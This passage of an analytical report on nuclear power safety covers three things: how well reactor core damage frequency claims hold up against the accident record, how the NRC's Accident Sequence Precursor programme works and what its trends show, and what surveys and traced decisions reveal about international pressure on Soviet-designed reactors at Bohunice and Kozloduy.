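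New designs have the lowest published CDFs, which Siu and colleagues put at 0.04 to 2 per million reactor-years. Raju, an Indian physicist, tested three such figures against the historical record, all for designs built or proposed in India. Raju counted eight commercial reactors that had suffered core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. The count falls to six if Fukushima's reactors are treated as one accident.

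Raju's simple version assumes a constant accident rate and starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After *N* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀*T*)^(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1)!

For the AP1000, an American design, λ₀ is 0.509 per million, so λ₀*T* is about 0.0078. With six accidents, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

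The second version allows for progress by having the accident rate fall exponentially with cumulative reactor-years, as in Rose and Sweeting's learning model. Raju treats all speeds of improvement as equally likely, up to a maximum at which reactors would have become 50 times safer by 2012.

| Design | Claimed CDF, per million reactor-years | Probability that the true rate is as low, constant rate | Probability with up to fiftyfold improvement |
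|---|---|---|---|
| VVER at Kudankulam (Russian) | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| EPR (French) | 0.708 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| AP1000 (American) | 0.509 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

These probabilities are based on counting Fukushima as one accident. Raju prefers to count its three reactors separately, which makes the probabilities even smaller. In the journal version, *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), Raju calls the conclusion robust against any reasonable variation in safety standards over time and between regions.

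The paper's tables date Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979, and the table behind the second version dates Chernobyl to 1984 instead of 1986. These errors do not affect the simple version, which does not use dates. In the second version, correcting them makes rapid improvement slightly less plausible. The probabilities fall by less than a fifth, which matters little because they are already so small.

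### Whether the test reaches new designs

A vendor can fairly answer the simple version of this objection by saying that its figure does not apply to older reactors. Calculated core damage frequencies for existing American plants are roughly 100 times the AP1000 figure, high enough to be compatible with the three major accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that near-accidents at Western plants imply a recent core damage frequency similar to the calculated ones. Raju's broader conclusion that the record shows probabilistic safety assessment to be a seriously flawed method therefore goes too far.

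Raju believes that the second version answers the reply, because it allows for improvement in safety and still rejects the vendors' figures. But the model limits that improvement to fiftyfold, which makes the vendor's claim for the AP1000 almost impossible before any accident data are used. If the rate fell fiftyfold over the whole record, the final rate would be only about 12 times lower than the historical average, while the AP1000 figure is nearly 800 times lower.

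With the same accidents, raising the limit to a thousandfold increases the probability for the AP1000 from about 1 in a trillion to about 2 in a million. With no limit, it is about 1 in 100. The extreme confidence in the table therefore comes mostly from the assumed limit, which Raju acknowledges affects the numbers. Some limit is reasonable, because it would be astonishing if a fleet had become thousands of times safer.

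A more basic problem is that the model has no separate accident rate for new designs. Its falling curve describes the average reactor in operation at each date, and in 2012 nearly all of those reactors were of older types. Testing the reply properly would require a second rate for new reactors and some evidence about it. The AP1000 and EPR units now running have fewer than 100 reactor-years between them, far short of the millions of accident-free reactor-years needed to support such claims.

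The vendors' figures are therefore unproven rather than refuted, but there are good reasons to doubt them. A total of 0.509 per million means core damage from all causes combined only once in about two million years. No site has flood or earthquake records that cover nearly that long, and one overlooked common cause of failure could add more risk than everything the calculation includes. Dang and colleagues also list limited operating experience and the reliability of passive safety systems, which work without pumps or outside power, among the unsolved problems in assessing new designs.

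Raju adds that reactor suppliers have refused to accept liability for accidents in India. At the accident frequency claimed for Kudankulam, insuring the full legal limit of about 25 billion rupees should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year. Raju infers that the industry does not trust its own numbers. The refusal is some evidence for this, but a company might refuse even a tiny risk of ruin, especially if a future government could raise the limit.

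Raju gives a more direct warning, using the example of a new aircraft. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. They vented smoke twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate.

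## What near-accidents show

A precursor is an event or plant fault that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage without causing it. The tsunami that crippled Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near-miss. One of its four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept its cores cooled. Precursors are much more common than core damage, and analysts rank them by how close they came to core damage, which is more relevant to safety than their cost. In the main published record, which is American, severe near-accidents have become much rarer, but most of the fall came before 1986.

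### How the American programme works

In 1978 a committee reviewing the first big US reactor study recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors as they appeared. The inquiry into Three Mile Island then called for a systematic evaluation of operating experience. The accident had followed a warning at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open in September 1977. The same kind of failure drained coolant from the reactor at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

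The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The method, as described in the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), has four steps:

1. Idaho National Laboratory screens the event reports that operators have to file. It looks for things like a loss of outside power or a failed safety pump, and rejects about 85 per cent of the reports.
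2. An analyst studies the rest. If inspectors have already assessed the risk of a fault, and no other equipment was out of service at the same time, the analyst normally adopts their result.
3. Otherwise the analyst changes the plant's probabilistic safety assessment to match what happened and runs it again.
4. The event counts as a precursor if the added chance of core damage is above a threshold, usually one in a million.

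The calculation in the third step depends on whether anything disrupted the plant. If something did, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst gives that event a probability of 1 and treats any equipment that failed as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not have worked. The result is the conditional core damage probability. If nothing disrupted the plant but inspectors found a fault, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

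The simple plant used earlier to explain these models can illustrate both. It loses outside power 0.05 times a year, and with common-cause failures its core damage frequency is 10.9 per million reactor-years. Every sequence begins with a loss of power, so the conditional probability after one is

0.0000109 / 0.05 = 0.00022

Now suppose that the power never fails, but one of the two diesel generators turns out to have been broken for 90 days. The chance of losing outside power in that time was 0.05 × 90/365, or 0.0123. With only one generator working, the probability that a loss of power would lead to core damage was 0.0029 instead of 0.0002. The fault therefore added 0.0123 × 0.0027, or about 33 in a million, to the probability of core damage, and it counts as a precursor even though the power never failed.

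The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost outside power on 24 July 2024 and shut down automatically. The emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The conditional core damage probability was 4 in a million, high enough for the event to count as a precursor.

A more dangerous event that year did not count as a precursor. In March a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and half of the plant's safety equipment lost outside power and had to run on a diesel generator. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. The calculated probability was 6 in a million, which was below the plant's threshold. The threshold for events of this kind is one in a million or the plant's own calculated risk from permanently losing its normal feedwater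 and condenser, whichever is higher. At Waterford that risk was 18 in a million. A plant at greater risk from this common type of failure therefore gets a higher threshold and may record fewer precursors, which makes the counts a poor way to rank plants.

### The results for 2015 to 2024

Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors that year. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 were "important" precursors, which means a probability of at least one in 10,000, and both were losses of outside power. One happened at Waterford during Hurricane Ida in 2021 and had a probability of 5 in 10,000, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program 2021 Annual Report* (2022).

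The NRC counted 149 precursors for 2008 to 2017 and 99 for 2012 to 2021. The count fell, but most tests detected a trend within the first period and most detected none within the second.

| Group of precursors | 2012–2021 | p-value | 2015–2024 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | falling | 0.00001 | no trend | 0.6 |
| Probability of at least 1 in 10,000 | no trend | 0.4 | no trend | 0.6 |
| Probability of at least 1 in 100,000 | falling | 0.01 | no trend | 0.3 |
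| Events that disrupted a plant | falling | 0.002 | no trend | 0.1 |
| Faults alone | falling | 0.001 | no trend | 0.8 |
| Losses of outside power | falling | 0.01 | no trend | 0.4 |
| Diesel generator failures | no trend | 0.9 | no trend | 0.2 |
| Boiling water reactors | falling | 0.02 | falling | 0.05 |
| Pressurised water reactors | falling | 0.0002 | no trend | 0.2 |

The two decades share the years 2015 to 2021, so apart from any later corrections, the difference of 25 between their totals means 2012–2014 had 25 more precursors than 2022–2024. The newer tests no longer include those high early counts. The number of precursors did fall, but the decline has since slowed or stopped.

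The one remaining fall, for boiling water reactors, is weak evidence. A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when there is no trend. For nine independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

The 37 per cent figure is approximate because the nine groups overlap, but one barely significant result among nine is not surprising. A common correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006. The result for boiling water reactors does not meet this stricter threshold, but four of the seven falls in the earlier decade do.

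Changes in reporting and in the models also affect the counts. In the 2021 report, the NRC noted that operators were filing fewer reports of failures they used to report, and it was looking for other sources. Two years later the NRC counted five precursors, and inspectors had found four of them without any event report from the operator. The models used to analyze plant faults have included earthquakes since 2018 and high winds since 2020, which tends to raise the later counts. Analysts now also give credit for the portable pumps and generators that plants acquired after Fukushima. This lowers the counts, but it at least reflects a real change at the plants.

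The NRC released the programme's 2025 report on 16 June 2026. Other official records for 2025 give no sign of a severe event. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025, which would include any precursor with a probability of one in 1,000 or more, describes seven events, none at a power plant. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) put 90 of the 95 operating reactors in the top performance category. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, however, NRC inspectors made a preliminary finding that the operator had failed to correct a leak of water into a diesel generator's oil. If the final finding were equally serious, the failure would count as a precursor.

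### Whether a flat trend shows that oversight works

The NRC sees no significant rise and infers that its oversight and licensing remain effective. It drew the same conclusion in 2021, when rates were falling in seven of the nine groups. If both falling and flat rates show that oversight works, only a significant rise could count against it, and the test is not good at detecting one.

With 74 precursors in ten years, a standard test for a steady trend has the following chances of detecting a rise:

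| Rise in the yearly rate from 2015 to 2024 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| by half | 20% |
| doubling | 47% |
| tripling | 85% |

If precursors had become twice as common over the decade, the test would have missed the change more often than not. This matters for failures of emergency diesel generators, which accounted for 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024. That tied with 1990–1992 for the most in the programme's history, although the country had more reactors in the early 1990s. The p-value was 0.2, so the rise did not count as a trend. It may be chance, but a p-value of 0.2 is no reason to dismiss it, and plants depend on these generators when outside power fails.

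In defence of the inference, the NRC wanted to know whether many small relaxations were adding up to a large increase in risk, because it has let operators use risk calculations to justify more flexible rules. The results are fair evidence against a very large increase, but they don't show how much the inspections contributed.

To measure the effect of its oversight, the NRC would need to estimate how many precursors the same plants would have had with weaker oversight. It could compare plants that moved to a new inspection regime at different dates, provided it did not choose the dates because of the plants' condition. Assigning extra inspections at random would be better still. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Operating Experience* concluded that staff use past events effectively when they inspect diesel generators, but that the wider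 programme needs updated guidance and assessment. An audit of how inspectors work cannot replace such a comparison, because it does not measure how many failures they prevent.

### Why a few events dominate the total

Counting precursors gives a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage the same weight as Hurricane Ida, which created a chance 500 times higher at Waterford. The NRC therefore also publishes an index that adds up these probabilities and averages them over the country's plants. The index has no significant trend either (p = 0.7).

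The index is closer to what matters than the count of precursors, but it is much less precise. The two important precursors account for about 65 per cent of the total risk from 2015 to 2024, and the other 72 for about 35 per cent. On average, one important precursor adds as much risk as 67 of the others. The count of 74 has a standard error of about 12 per cent from chance alone, while the summed risk has one of at least 46 per cent, about the same as a count of five equal events.

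If the true average is two important precursors per decade, there is a 14 per cent chance of none and a 14 per cent chance of four or more. With none, the total would fall by about two-thirds. With four or more, it would typically rise by about two-thirds or more. Either could happen without any change in the safety of any plant. The previous results had the same problem. The 2021 report attributes about 60 per cent of the risk to five events and 47 per cent to the other 94. Those shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one is wrong, but the five events made up more than half of the risk on either figure.

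### From near-accidents to a core damage rate

Precursors can also provide an estimate of the core damage frequency. If each precursor *i* had a probability *p*ᵢ of ending in core damage, and the reactors ran for *T* reactor-years, then

core damage frequency ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ₙ) / *T*

A hundred events with a probability of 1 per cent each are worth one expected core damage accident.

The strongest sign of improvement is in the most severe events. The NRC publishes a list of "significant" precursors, those with at least a one in 1,000 probability of core damage. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core was damaged there. The table adds up the listed probabilities.

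| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 33 | 0.96 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| since 2000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Near-accidents alone in the 1970s add up to almost one expected core damage accident, and one such accident occurred. Two events make up most of that sum. In 1975 an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables at Browns Ferry, and all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor stopped working, which adds 0.4. In 1978 a failed power supply at Rancho Seco in California gave the operators false readings while a steam generator boiled dry, which adds 0.3. Even without these two events, the sum fell by a factor of six from the 1970s to the 1980s, while the number of reactors grew.

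The fall continued, with 15 of the 16 significant precursors since 1980 happening before 2000. If the rate had stayed constant and half of American reactor operation since 1980 had come before 2000, the chance of so many early events would be about 1 in 3,900. Less than half did, so the chance is even lower. The NRC has changed its screening criteria and models, so the sizes of these declines are rough, but it is hard to believe that analysts would now overlook dozens of events as serious as those of the 1970s.

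Wheatley and colleagues used the full set of American precursors to estimate core damage frequency over time. They report that it fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, but their regional table implies a smaller fall. Excluding Three Mile Island, the table lists 2.5 expected core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for the whole American record of 4,300 reactor-years, and 0.6 for the 3,440 reactor-years since 1980. The rate over the earlier 860 reactor-years must therefore have been about 10 per 10,000, roughly 17 times the later rate. Including Three Mile Island raises the early rate to about 22 per 10,000, roughly 36 times the later rate. The hundredfold figure probably comes from comparing the 1970s with the most recent years instead of the average since 1980.

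Each of these falls is large, and precursors are the best evidence so far that reactors in one country, the United States, became safer. They are much weaker evidence for the international regime. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes the NRC required after Three Mile Island. Only six of the significant precursors happened after Chernobyl, and only one after the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996. By then these events were already so rare in the United States that the Convention could hardly have produced a visible drop.

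The estimates also depend on the models they are supposed to check. Analysts can observe how often outside power failed or a generator broke, but they take the chance that everything else would also have failed from a probabilistic safety assessment. If that model underestimates how often one cause disables several backups, the precursor estimate will usually be too low for the same reason. Wheatley and colleagues take the similarity between recent precursor estimates and calculated core damage frequencies as support for the calculated frequencies. It is some support, since the observed events could have been far more frequent than the models assumed, but the two figures are not independent.

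### Causes outside the plant

The ETH Zurich team has since applied this approach to precursors from many countries. Building a detailed model of every plant was impractical, so they used generic models of common reactor types to calculate how close each event came to core damage. From this, they estimated that 95 per cent of the risk comes from causes outside the plant's own systems. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub also calculate that new reactors designed to address these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's fleet. With 417 reactors, that is one in about 125,000 reactor-years, compared with one in 20,551 so far.

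The American figures also support this. Natural phenomena caused only five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but Hurricane Ida caused one of the five. If the 95 per cent is roughly right, removing every accident that begins inside a plant would lower the total risk by only about 5 per cent. Better operation would reduce the risk by more than that, because well-maintained generators and well-trained crews also protect a plant in a storm. But a regime that improved everyday operation and neglected floods and earthquakes would leave most of the risk.

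The share is uncertain because a few very large events dominate any such sum. Estimating the share also requires a model that includes the outside hazards.

### Precursors that a model cannot recognise

If a risk model omits a hazard, analysts who use it will also miss the precursors to that hazard. Fukushima Daiichi ran for decades with most of its backup generators in places that a large tsunami could flood. The American method would class this as a plant fault. But if the model included no tsunami that large, moving the generators to higher ground would not have changed the calculated core damage frequency, so no analyst would have counted the fault, and the record would have looked good until the tsunami struck.

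Most of the NRC's plant models still do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts have to judge those risks separately, using operators' own studies or assessments from the 1990s. This is a serious gap because the worst precursor on the NRC's list was a fire.

Precursors can still reveal some of what a model lacks. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models missed 30 per cent of the non-negligible precursors from 2000 to 2010. Analysts noticed those events anyway, because the screening rules let an experienced reviewer select any event that could have led to core damage. Analysts can then extend the model. This works when something visibly goes wrong, but it helps much less with a hazard that has never struck the plant and that nobody has thought to look for.

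### What is public outside the United States

The American record is unusually open. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* links to a database of every precursor since the programme began, with the final analysis of each, so outsiders can check the probabilities as well as the counts.

Nothing comparable exists for the whole world. Technical bodies in France and Germany also analyse precursors, but Wheatley and colleagues say the methods, aims and published figures of these bodies differ too much for easy comparison. For most countries outside the United States, the team had to estimate probabilities from ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, and these estimates are very imprecise. The team had no data for China, a large omission because China has built more reactors than any other country in recent decades.

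The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which national authorities exchange detailed reports on events and their causes. The full reports are confidential to the participating organisations, and the public gets periodic summaries of the lessons. The usual defence of this confidentiality is that states and operators report more frankly when their mistakes will not appear in the press. This is plausible, and frank reports may well prevent accidents. But outsiders cannot use the full reports to test whether precursors have become rarer worldwide.

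Opening the archive would only partly solve the problem. National authorities choose which events to submit, so a change in the number of reports could reflect a change in their willingness to report. Someone would also have to calculate a core damage probability for each event, using models that many countries do not publish.

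## What participants report and what traced decisions show

Officials who take part in the international regime can say why a plant or a law was changed, and the documents behind the decision can show whether they are right. Statistics on accidents, calculated risk and near-accidents do not include these reasons. Nearly all the governments that answered a 2009 survey thought that the Convention on Nuclear Safety had helped. Documents show that outside pressure changed some of Europe's most dangerous reactors, although it worked best when it came with money or was part of the terms for joining the European Union.

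### What governments told American auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal policy for Congress. Its *Nuclear Safety* (2010) examined whether the Convention was achieving its main aim, the safe operation of power reactors worldwide. GAO sent a survey to 64 parties to the Convention, and 32 answered between October and December 2009. GAO (2010) also published the survey question by question. The auditors interviewed representatives of 17 parties, eight of which had not answered the survey, so they heard from 40 in all.

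| What the Convention did | Very useful, or greatly improved | Somewhat | Little or nothing | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened safety worldwide | 18 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Strengthened safety in the respondent's country | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Communication among the international nuclear community | 22 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Influencing other parties to improve safety | 16 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Examination of the respondent's own nuclear programme | 9 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
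| Sharing of technical solutions | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Communication within the respondent's own nuclear community | 7 | 14 | 9 | 1 |

Twenty-nine of the 32 parties told GAO that the Convention had been at least somewhat useful for safety worldwide. About the same share said so of their own countries, but only 8 of 31 chose "very useful" there. Respondents know their own country best, so the more modest answer is probably the better evidence. Both answers could be right if the Convention helped a few countries a great deal and the rest a little.

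GAO's respondents rated international communication highest among the specific benefits in the table. They rated the sharing of technical solutions much lower, and nine saw no improvement in communication at home. Contact between regulators may well make plants safer, but less directly than a new pump or a better procedure would.

Half the parties did not answer. If all of those had thought the Convention useless, the 91 per cent would drop to 45. The missing answers are unlikely to matter much, because the parties that answered operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors, and most of the others had few or none.

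Half the respondents also told GAO that the Convention was less useful because it had no performance metrics, meaning agreed measures of whether plants were becoming safer. Half lacked the resources to take full part in review meetings, and more than three-quarters could not send people to all the group sessions, which run at the same time. Most wanted the public to see more of the results, although about two-thirds opposed letting the public watch the meetings.

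GAO concluded that without metrics there was no systematic way to measure where safety had improved. The State Department replied that it might be hard to find metrics that meant the same thing in so many countries. The United States proposed metrics anyway in 2011, and another country did so in 2012, but GAO's follow-up found no consensus, and the parties did not discuss the idea at the 2014 review meeting. Openness has improved more, and World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* later reported that all parties had made their national reports public for the first time.

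### Informed and interested witnesses

The officials who answer such surveys know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as which questions from other countries led to changes in their own. Chinese and Pakistani representatives told GAO that the Convention had influenced their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. In a smaller example, American officials said the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators after other parties questioned its national report in 2008.

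The same officials have reasons to think well of the Convention. Many of them write its reports and attend its meetings, so calling it useless would mean calling part of their own work useless. The Convention also requires governments to give regulators more authority, staff and money, which regulators tend to favour. The auditors promised not to identify anyone's answers, so respondents had little need to flatter other governments, but confidentiality would not remove their attachment to their own work.

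Specific testimony deserves more weight than general approval, especially when the testimony is slightly awkward for the speaker. A government gains little by admitting that foreigners prompted it to reform its regulator. But even the Chinese and Pakistani officials could only guess what their countries would have done without the Convention. Both countries were expanding nuclear power and would have needed stronger regulators anyway.

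### What the IAEA's own assessments measure

The IAEA provides the Convention's secretariat and organises the review missions, so its assessments also come from inside the regime. Many of them measure activity. For example, the IAEA's anniversary article credits the Convention with significant improvements and reports that it has 96 members and that the parties adopted 13 changes to the review process in September 2024. It also quotes a Slovak official who found the self-assessment behind each national report useful, which is evidence of satisfaction. The article has no data on plant safety.

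The thousands of written questions that parties exchange also measure activity. In the latest round, one party asked Slovakia how it had made the containments of its existing plants more airtight. The *National Report of the Slovak Republic* (Nuclear Regulatory Authority of the Slovak Republic, 2026) lists work at the Mochovce plant in reply, such as resealing airtight doors. The other party may have learned something useful, but Slovakia had already done the work, so the question cannot have caused it.

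Follow-up missions come closer to measuring safety, because they check whether a plant has acted on earlier recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International describes a five-day follow-up visit to Mochovce, two years after the original review. A high completion rate would show that operators act on the advice, but it would be weak evidence of lower risk if most of the recommendations were minor.

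In June 2002, an IAEA team visited Kozloduy, a Bulgarian plant, and compared two reactors with the Agency's 1991 findings there. The IAEA (2002) reported sizeable progress in both design and operation. Such a comparison can show that a plant improved, but the Agency was partly judging work it had recommended, and inspecting equipment cannot establish why the owner bought it.

### How process tracing works

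Process tracing is a method for finding out what caused a single event. The analyst starts from an undisputed change, such as a new pump or a closed reactor, and follows the decision back through orders, budgets, letters and minutes. They then compare two explanations, that an international demand caused the change or that it would have happened anyway, and work out what evidence to expect under each.

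If the demand caused the change:

- the demand came before the decision
- the decision dealt with the faults that the foreign experts had named, including some that the operator had no plans to fix
- the government or operator held out until the pressure increased.

If the change would have happened anyway:

- plans or budgets for it existed before the demand
- similar plants that faced no such demand made the same change at about the same time.

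Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation, as with the Bayes factors for accident counts. Suppose a plant is upgraded after a foreign mission. That sequence is certain if the mission caused the upgrade. But governments often invite missions when they already intend to upgrade, so the same sequence might have an 80 per cent chance even if the mission made no difference. Observing it would then multiply the odds that the mission caused the upgrade by only 1.25.

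Suppose a government argues publicly for keeping a reactor open and then closes it on the date set in a treaty. The chance of this might be 50 per cent if the treaty mattered and 2 per cent if it did not, so observing it would multiply the odds that the treaty mattered by 25. Political scientists call evidence this strong a smoking gun. The percentages are invented to illustrate why the order of events alone is weak evidence.

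### Soviet-designed reactors after 1990

The VVER-440 model 230 is an early Soviet reactor cooled by pressurised water. Its designers assumed in the early 1960s that the main cooling pipes would not break, so they designed the emergency systems to handle only a leak equal to a hole 32 millimetres across. The largest pipes are about 500 millimetres wide. The reactors also lack the strong containment building that most Western plants have.

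#### The missions of 1991

*Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* dates the start of the IAEA's programme on these reactors to September 1990, after the states that ran them asked for help. In 1991, IAEA teams visited ten of the reactors: two at Bohunice V1 in Czechoslovakia, four at Kozloduy, and four in Russia at Novovoronezh and Kola.

The teams and a related design review identified about 1,300 specific problems. The IAEA's *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants* (1992) grouped these into about 100 issues and placed 60 of them in the two most serious categories, which called for immediate action. The Agency could not order any action, and the report left each national authority to decide which issues applied to its plants. It also warned that some repairs would be worth their cost only if the plants were going to run for a long time.

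#### The upgrades at Bohunice V1

*Backfitting of Nuclear Power Plant Bohunice V1 in Slovakia* (Ferenc, 1999) describes what happened next at Bohunice. Ferenc was an interested party, having worked for VUJE, one of the project's contractors, but the paper names the regulator's orders and gives the calculated core damage frequency before and after the first round of work.

| Stage | Regulator's order | Cost | CDF per million reactor-years |
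|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrades | – | – | 1,700 |
| First upgrade, 1991–1993 | Decisions 5/91 and 213/92, with 95 measures | $67 million | 890 |
| Second upgrade, 1996–2000 | Decision 1/94, a condition for operating after 1995 | $200 million (budget) | at most 100 (target) |

The first upgrade roughly halved the calculated risk, subject to the usual doubts about before-and-after calculations. Fires contributed 30 per cent of the risk before the upgrade and 2 per cent afterwards, so better fire protection accounts for about 60 per cent of the reduction. The second upgrade dealt with the old assumption about pipes by requiring the plant to withstand a 200-millimetre break under pessimistic assumptions and a 500-millimetre break under realistic ones.

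Even an improvement this large does not show up in accident counts. The two reactors ran for about 28 more reactor-years after the first upgrade. Over that time, a reduction of 810 per million reactor-years prevents an average of 0.02 core damage accidents.

The documents link the upgrades partly to foreign experts. Ferenc writes that the regulator based Decision 5/91 on recommendations from national and international missions, but gives only the year of the decision. The IAEA team came in April 1991 and the ranking of issues followed that autumn, so the decision may have come before much of the Agency's advice. The operator had also been modifying the plant since it opened, and Ferenc counts more than 1,200 design changes. Some further upgrading would surely have happened without the IAEA.

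Political change is another possible cause. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia ended in late 1989, and the new government might have tightened nuclear safety even if the IAEA had not existed. The same change could have led to the request for an IAEA mission. The case for the Agency's influence would be much stronger if some of the 81 measures in Decision 5/91 addressed faults that only its team had found.

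#### Foreign money at Kozloduy

At Kozloduy the link between review and funding is easier to see. The IAEA reports that other countries began to pay for safety improvements after its 1991 review. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, supports the timing. By December 1991 the European Community was funding an emergency programme at the plant, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators was managing urgent repairs to the older reactors.

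Kozloduy's managers expected safety investment from 1991 to 2006 to exceed €700 million. According to GAO, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed $1.9 billion across all countries with Soviet-designed reactors by the time of the audit. The Convention did not pay for this work, and GAO, which lists American and European safety aid in detail, notes that none of it was linked to the treaty.

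The G7 adopted a programme of action on these reactors in 1992 and set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development the following year. Donors wanted recipient countries to close their oldest reactors in return for aid, but the promises to close them proved weak. Tobias Münchmeyer, a Greenpeace campaigner, told RFE/RL (2000) that four Kozloduy reactors were supposed to close in 1997 and 1998. All four were still running when he spoke. He argued that governments were using short-term upgrades paid for by the West to justify keeping old plants open. If he was right, some of the aid made the reactors safer to run each year but also kept them running longer.

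#### The closures

The European Union could apply stronger pressure through membership negotiations. In December 1998 it agreed to use them to press for early reactor closures, the UK government told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria accepted closure dates. Lithuania's two reactors, at Ignalina, were of the Chernobyl type. The European Commission's *Nuclear Decommissioning Assistance Programme data* (2011) lists the dates and the aid planned up to 2013.

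| Plant | Reactors | Shut on 31 December of | EU aid, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | 2004 and 2009 | 1,367 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | 2006 and 2008 | 613 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 4 | 2002 and 2006 | 868 |

The clearest case is Bulgaria's closure of Kozloduy 3 and 4. WENRA's *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000), which gave the views of the heads of western Europe's nuclear regulators, found that Kozloduy 1–4 had improved but were still not acceptably safe. In 2002 an IAEA team judged units 3 and 4 more favourably, finding that they could now cope with a break in any primary pipe. About three months later Bulgaria still accepted 2006 as their closure date. BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025) reprints the Bulgarian news agency's report from that day, in which ministers asked for another technical check that might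 allow a later date. The two reactors shut on 31 December 2006, the day before Bulgaria joined the European Union.

Other evidence suggests that these countries would have kept their reactors. In 1999 the Slovak government was considering running Bohunice V1 until 2010, according to Ferenc. When gas supplies failed in early 2009, politicians in the region spoke of restarting closed reactors, as the European Commission records, but nobody did. Russia and Armenia, which were not joining the European Union, kept reactors of the same type running. The World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* lists expected shutdown dates for those reactors between 2016 and 2019.

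### How much each kind of pressure contributed

No document divides the credit in percentages, but the cases do show where each kind of pressure mattered.

| Change | Contribution of non-binding review | Contribution of money or binding conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First Bohunice upgrade | Foreign and national experts named the faults | The national regulator ordered the repairs |
| Second Bohunice upgrade | International practice set the goal | The plant could not run after 1995 without it |
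| Kozloduy upgrades | The IAEA's review drew attention to the plant | Foreign aid paid for part of the work |
| Closures | Foreign experts supplied the safety case, but disagreed about Kozloduy 3 and 4 | EU membership depended on them |

Safety reviews seem to have helped mainly by identifying what regulators and donors should fix first. This mattered because money spent on the wrong faults would have reduced risk much less. But advice alone did not close any of the eight reactors. Officials in Brussels told GAO that the Convention was never meant to shut unsafe reactors, and that the European Union had instead used membership to do this. Governments did not adopt the Convention until 1994, so it also cannot have caused the first Bohunice upgrade.

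The binding conditions did not necessarily reduce risk the most. Closing Bohunice V1 early, instead of running it until 2010, removed about six reactor-years of operation. If the second upgrade met its target of 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, the expected number of accidents in those six reactor-years was 0.0006, about a fortieth of what the first upgrade prevented. Over twenty extra years at each reactor, it would have been 0.004, well below the roughly 0.02 that the first upgrade prevented.

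This comparison probably undervalues closure. It assumes the target was met, and it counts core damage but not how much radioactive material might escape from a plant with weak containment. Closure also removes dangers that the risk model leaves out. Even so, the repairs that experts recommended and a national regulator enforced may have done more for safety at Bohunice than the better-known closure.

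### Japan before Fukushima

International review can achieve little when a government need not act on it, as Japan's case shows. In 2007 an IAEA team advised Japan to clarify the division of work between its two nuclear safety bodies. The Convention's 2008 review meeting also discussed doubts about the independence of some countries' regulators, but according to GAO, the public summary covered this discussion only briefly. So outsiders could not tell whether the other parties had pressed Japan on this point.

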